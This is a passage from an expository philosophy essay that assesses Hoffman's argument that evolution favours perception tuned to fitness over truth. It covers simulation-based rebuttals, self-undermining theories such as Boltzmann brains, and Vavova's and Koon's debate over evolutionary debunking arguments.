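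A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a creature lays its eggs in pools of four possible depths, all equally likely. Eggs dry out in the shallowest pools and get too cold in the deepest, so depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 1, 3, 3 and 1 to the creature. It always chooses between two pools whose depths are independent. It cannot see their depths, but each pool looks either red or green to it.

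- If it groups pools by quantity, depths 1 and 2 look red, and depths 3 and 4 look green. Red pools pay 2 on average and so do green ones, so the colors are no help and the creature earns 2 on average.
- If it groups pools by payoff, depths 1 and 4 look red, and depths 2 and 3 look green. It picks a green pool whenever there is one, and earns 3. Both pools are red one time in four, and then it earns 1. Its average is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5.

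Creatures that group things by payoff will leave more offspring, even though they cannot tell a puddle from a lake. Hoffman and his colleagues found the same result in simulations.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which they present as support for Hoffman's theory. It compares two ways of choosing between signals rather than two ways of grouping things. An organism with the "Truth" strategy finds the most likely state of the world for each signal, then picks the signal whose most likely state has the highest payoff. One with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of every state that could have produced each signal, weighted by probability, and picks the signal with the highest average.

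One can retell their numerical example with smells. Three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points, and the best food is rare. A sweet smell most likely comes from the food worth 4, and a sour smell from the food worth 3, so the Truth strategy picks the sweet smell. But a sour smell comes from the best food one time in five, and a sweet smell only one time in thirteen. On average the sour smell is worth 6.6 points and the sweet smell 5, so the Fitness-only strategy picks the sour smell and does better.

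A strategy that chooses the highest average payoff will, unsurprisingly, get it. Prakash and colleagues also estimate how often this strategy will drive the Truth strategy to extinction. Over all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, they put the chance at (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) or more, where *n* is the number of different signals. This is one third for 4 signals and 98% for 101. They get this figure by counting the ways the two strategies' favorite signals could pair up and treating every pairing as equally likely. That assumption is doubtful, because both strategies tend to favor signals that go with high payoffs.

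A more serious problem is that both strategies receive the same signals, so the theorem does not compare accurate perceptions with inaccurate ones. The Truth strategy loses because it considers only the most likely state, while the Fitness-only calculation takes account of how likely each food really is. Someone who cared about truth would also want to know that a sour smell has a one in five chance of coming from the best food. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to act on one's best guess alone, but the example with the pools better supports Hoffman's view of perception.

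### Creatures with more than one task

The creature in that example uses pools for only one purpose. Suppose it also hides in them from birds, and deeper pools are safer, so the benefits of hiding at the four depths, from shallowest to deepest, are 1, 1, 3 and 3.

| Depth | Payoff for laying eggs | Payoff for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

Grouping by the payoff for eggs still earns the creature 2.5 for laying eggs, but only 2 for hiding. Grouping by depth earns 2 for laying eggs and 2.5 for hiding. If the tasks are equally common, both groupings average 2.25, and no other way of using two colors does better. To earn 2.5 on both tasks, the creature must tell all four depths apart, because any two depths have different payoffs for at least one task. Selection would then favor a separate color for each depth, even though it rewards only payoffs.

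Martínez makes this objection with a more detailed model in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. He first reproduces Hoffman's result. A creature uses four signals to choose among three resources, and resources of middling quantity give the highest payoff. Signals that preserve the order of the quantities yield an average payoff of at most 0.48, compared with 0.67 for signals that follow the payoffs.

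He then changes the model to resemble certain bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark color. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best trees have a smell of strength 0.2 if their bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light. The two kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it faces.

| What the beetle's sense of smell does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows the payoffs for one kind of bark | 0.40 |
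| Marks the best smells for both kinds as good | 0.44 |
| Ranks smells by strength | 0.66 |

A beetle that can rank smells by strength can look for weak ones on dark trees and strong ones on light trees, but a beetle that can only sense that a smell is "good" cannot tell which kind of bark it is good for. If the ideal smell strengths for the two kinds of tree are close together, the beetle in effect has only one task, and signals that follow the payoffs again do better. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for creatures that act on a single cue without combining it with other information.

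Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, let such creatures evolve in a simulation based on Hoffman's. Each of 1,000 creatures saw 11 levels of a resource as either red or green, with the colors initially assigned at random. In every generation they made 100 choices among 2 to 11 resources. A creature always knew each level's payoff for its current task, and chose the color with the higher expected payoff. Creatures with higher payoffs left more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations in how they saw a level. Berke and colleagues counted a way of seeing as veridical, or accurate, if all the red levels were below all the green ones or vice versa. For each number of tasks, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each.

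| Number of possible tasks | Runs in which the most common way of seeing was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

About 99% of the possible ways of seeing were not veridical, so chance cannot explain these results. Veridical perception can also win without thousands of tasks if the tasks are different enough. In a second set of simulations with only two tasks, it won in 10% of runs when the payoffs were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

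The results depend on the assumption that a creature sees things the same way whatever it is doing. If a pool looked different to a frog when it was searching for food than when it was searching for somewhere to lay eggs, the frog could have a different misleading perception for each task. In support of the assumption, Berke and colleagues point to visual illusions in which two lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals and beliefs affect perception. They also expect the results to fail for a creature that can perceive more dimensions of the world than it has tasks, since it could devote a separate dimension to each task.

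"Veridical" also means very little here, since a creature that sees eleven levels in two colors knows only whether there is more or less of something. Hoffman suspects that even space and time belong to our perceptions and not to reality. These simulations cannot test that, because they assume a real quantity with a real order, but Hoffman's own simulations assume the same. Hoffman's were meant to show that creatures lose track of such an order when selection rewards only payoffs. That is usually wrong for creatures with many different tasks.

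### Whether Hoffman's argument undermines biology

Another objection would apply even if Hoffman's simulations had been realistic. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils, finches and fruit flies. If perception does not show people what the world is like, it is unclear why anyone should believe what biologists report. In *Debunking interface theory*, Bagwell (2023) argues that this makes Hoffman's argument self-defeating. In Woods's terms, it is self-effacing.

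Hoffman can appeal to what some writers call Universal Darwinism, the idea that selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, whether or not it is a physical organism. The mathematics of selection could then hold even if there were no physical organisms. Bagwell thinks this response leads to a fatal dilemma. Mathematics alone clearly does not show that selection shaped human eyes. The evidence for that comes from ordinary biology. Bagwell adds in *Ordinary Object Beliefs and Scientific Theory* that a version of evolutionary theory without objects must be much more complicated to explain as much as the original.

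In their reply, *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, Hoffman and Manish Singh argue that Bagwell falsely assumes that the mathematics of a scientific theory cannot "dethrone its fundamental concepts". They are right that it sometimes can. General relativity, for example, implies that its own description of spacetime breaks down at singularities. But physicists test general relativity by observing planets and starlight far from any singularity, so the breakdown does not undermine their evidence. Hoffman's conclusion, by contrast, applies to all perception, including every observation that biologists have made.

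Hoffman could instead use his opponents' biology without accepting it himself, as the ancient sceptics did with their opponents' premises. He would then be arguing that people who accept evolution cannot also think that perception is accurate. This argument would be consistent and, if it worked, important, but it would not show which of the two beliefs to give up. It also requires that evolution make accurate perception unlikely, which Martínez's model and the simulations by Berke and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

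### Physical theories that undermine their own evidence

Physicists have a similar problem with some of their theories. The philosopher of physics Jeffrey Barrett calls a theory empirically incoherent if, were it true, we would have no good evidence for it. One of his examples is the bare theory, a version of quantum mechanics that applies the usual equation to everything, including observers, and adds nothing else. If a particle is in a superposition of two states, an observer who measures it ends up in a superposition of having recorded each result. The theory implies that the observer will sincerely report having found one definite result, although there was none. But physicists accept quantum mechanics because of results that experimenters reported, and if the bare theory is true, many of those results never happened.

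The physicist Sean Carroll discusses a stranger case, called a Boltzmann brain. Given enough time, particles moving at random would form any arrangement, including a brain with detailed memories of a life it never had. In some models the universe lasts forever, and Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber people with real pasts. Someone who accepts such a model should apparently conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But then their memories of telescopes and physics lectures are accidents, and they have no reason to accept the model.

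Carroll calls such models cognitively unstable and recommends giving them very little credence. This seems sensible, because anyone who believed one of these models on the basis of evidence would lose their reason to trust that evidence. But this does not show that the models are false. A Boltzmann brain might happen to think through Carroll's argument and wrongly conclude that it was not a Boltzmann brain.

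A theory can imply that some observations are unreliable without having this problem. The psychology of vision explains why people misjudge the lengths of lines in certain drawings. Psychologists discovered the error by measuring the lines with rulers, and the explanation gives them no reason to doubt the measurements.

### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova argues that anyone who debunks beliefs needs something like the rulers. Her example is the argument that evolution makes our moral beliefs untrustworthy, since selection favored whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce. To conclude that these beliefs are probably mistaken, the debunker has to hold that what is right differs from what helped our ancestors reproduce. This is plausible, since having as many babies as possible might be good for a person's genes, but few people think morality requires it. However, the belief that morality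 doesn't require it is itself a moral belief, so the debunker faces a dilemma.

- Suppose we may rely on some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is generally good. Evolution would have inclined us to believe these things, so it got some of morality right. We can then use the beliefs it got right to find and correct the others.
- Suppose we may not rely on any moral beliefs. Then for all we know, morality requires exactly what evolution favored. We therefore have no reason to think that evolution led us astray.

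Vavova uses the analogy of a person who has to judge whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing. If they know nothing about what is in either box, they cannot say that the contents probably differ.

Debunkers object to using a set of beliefs to show that those same beliefs are reliable. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) illustrates the worry with an astrologer, who cannot show that horoscopes are reliable by consulting the stars. Koon also denies that the debunker needs any moral beliefs. Someone who learns that a roulette wheel determined what they believe about a subject should stop trusting the belief, even if they know nothing else about the subject. Koon thinks the evolution of morality was similar to roulette in important ways.

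Vavova discusses a similar case, in which a person who knows no history forms a belief about who the 19th US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. The belief has a 1 in 45 chance of being right. Vavova replies that the person still has relevant knowledge, because they know that nothing guides their hand to the right name and that the draw does not determine who was president. A debunker would have to show that evolution is equally unconnected with morality, and cannot do so without assuming something about morality.

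Koon seems to be right that a person can learn that a belief is unreliable while knowing very little about its subject. Knowing that they drew a president's name from a hat gives them reason to distrust it, but doesn't help them find the right one. The promise that we can always correct ourselves is therefore too optimistic if it means using only our other beliefs about the same subject. But the person can look up the president in an encyclopedia, and they already needed to know about hats and chance to see the problem. A debunking argument against *all* beliefs would rule out relying on either the encyclopedia or what they know about hats and chance.

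### A debunking argument against every belief

Vavova holds that debunking arguments can never show that no belief deserves our trust, even if human brains, languages and cultures produce every belief, because people can recognize evidence of error only by relying on other beliefs. Nagel reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can assess reason from outside.

Koon has a reply that may seem to help the general debunker. Suppose Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, an imaginary drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe. He suspends judgment about the moral questions. A critic says that Eric should ignore the drug, because his decision relies on a principle about how to respond to evidence, and the drug may have distorted that too. This is plainly bad advice. Koon points out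 that losing confidence in the principle does not restore Eric's moral opinions and only gives him more to be unsure about. By the same reasoning, a debunking argument that undermines its own premises would not make the beliefs it challenged trustworthy again.

Koon is right about Eric, but in Koon's example the drug does not affect Eric's ability to learn facts about the drug, so he can read the label on the bottle. Suppose instead he read on the label that the drug makes people misread every label. If he trusted what he read, he would have a reason not to trust it, and if he didn't trust it, he would lose his reason for thinking he had taken such a drug. He might reasonably feel uneasy and wait before doing anything important, but the label could not give him a stable reason to believe that he misreads every label.

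A defender of the general argument might answer that we should distrust our minds even if they are reliable. If they are, we should trust the arguments we find convincing, and one of those is the argument that our minds are unreliable.

The flaw in this is that even reliable minds make mistakes, and the debunking argument may be one of them. People must therefore doubt either nearly everything they believe or this one argument. To accept the argument, they would have to be surer of its premises than of their other beliefs, but the premises depend on those beliefs. For example, the evidence that human brains evolved cannot be better than the evidence that fossils exist, and nobody can be surer of what sociologists found in archives than of their own ability to read.

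It therefore seems that nobody could rationally accept a completely general debunking argument, at least not with confidence. A person could still respond to one by becoming a little less sure of everything, including the argument. That attitude is stable, and it may be wise for people who have often been wrong, but it is much weaker than concluding that no belief deserves trust.

None of this shows that our beliefs are reliable. Vavova says that answering the debunker does not vindicate the beliefs under attack. If a brain injury impaired all of someone's reasoning, the patient might be unable to justifiably conclude that this had happened. A doctor could see the impairment, and the patient's inability to do so would give the doctor no reason to trust the patient. If all human reasoning had a similar fault, there might be no one able to detect it, but the fault would still exist.

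People can get some evidence of their reliability by using their minds to study how minds work. The simulations of creatures with many tasks are a modest example. Accurate perception could have died out in them however many tasks the creatures had, which would have been a reason to worry. Because that result was possible, the simulations are better evidence than a book's own claim to be reliable. But if human reasoning were faulty throughout, people could also misjudge the simulations and might find the results just as reassuring.
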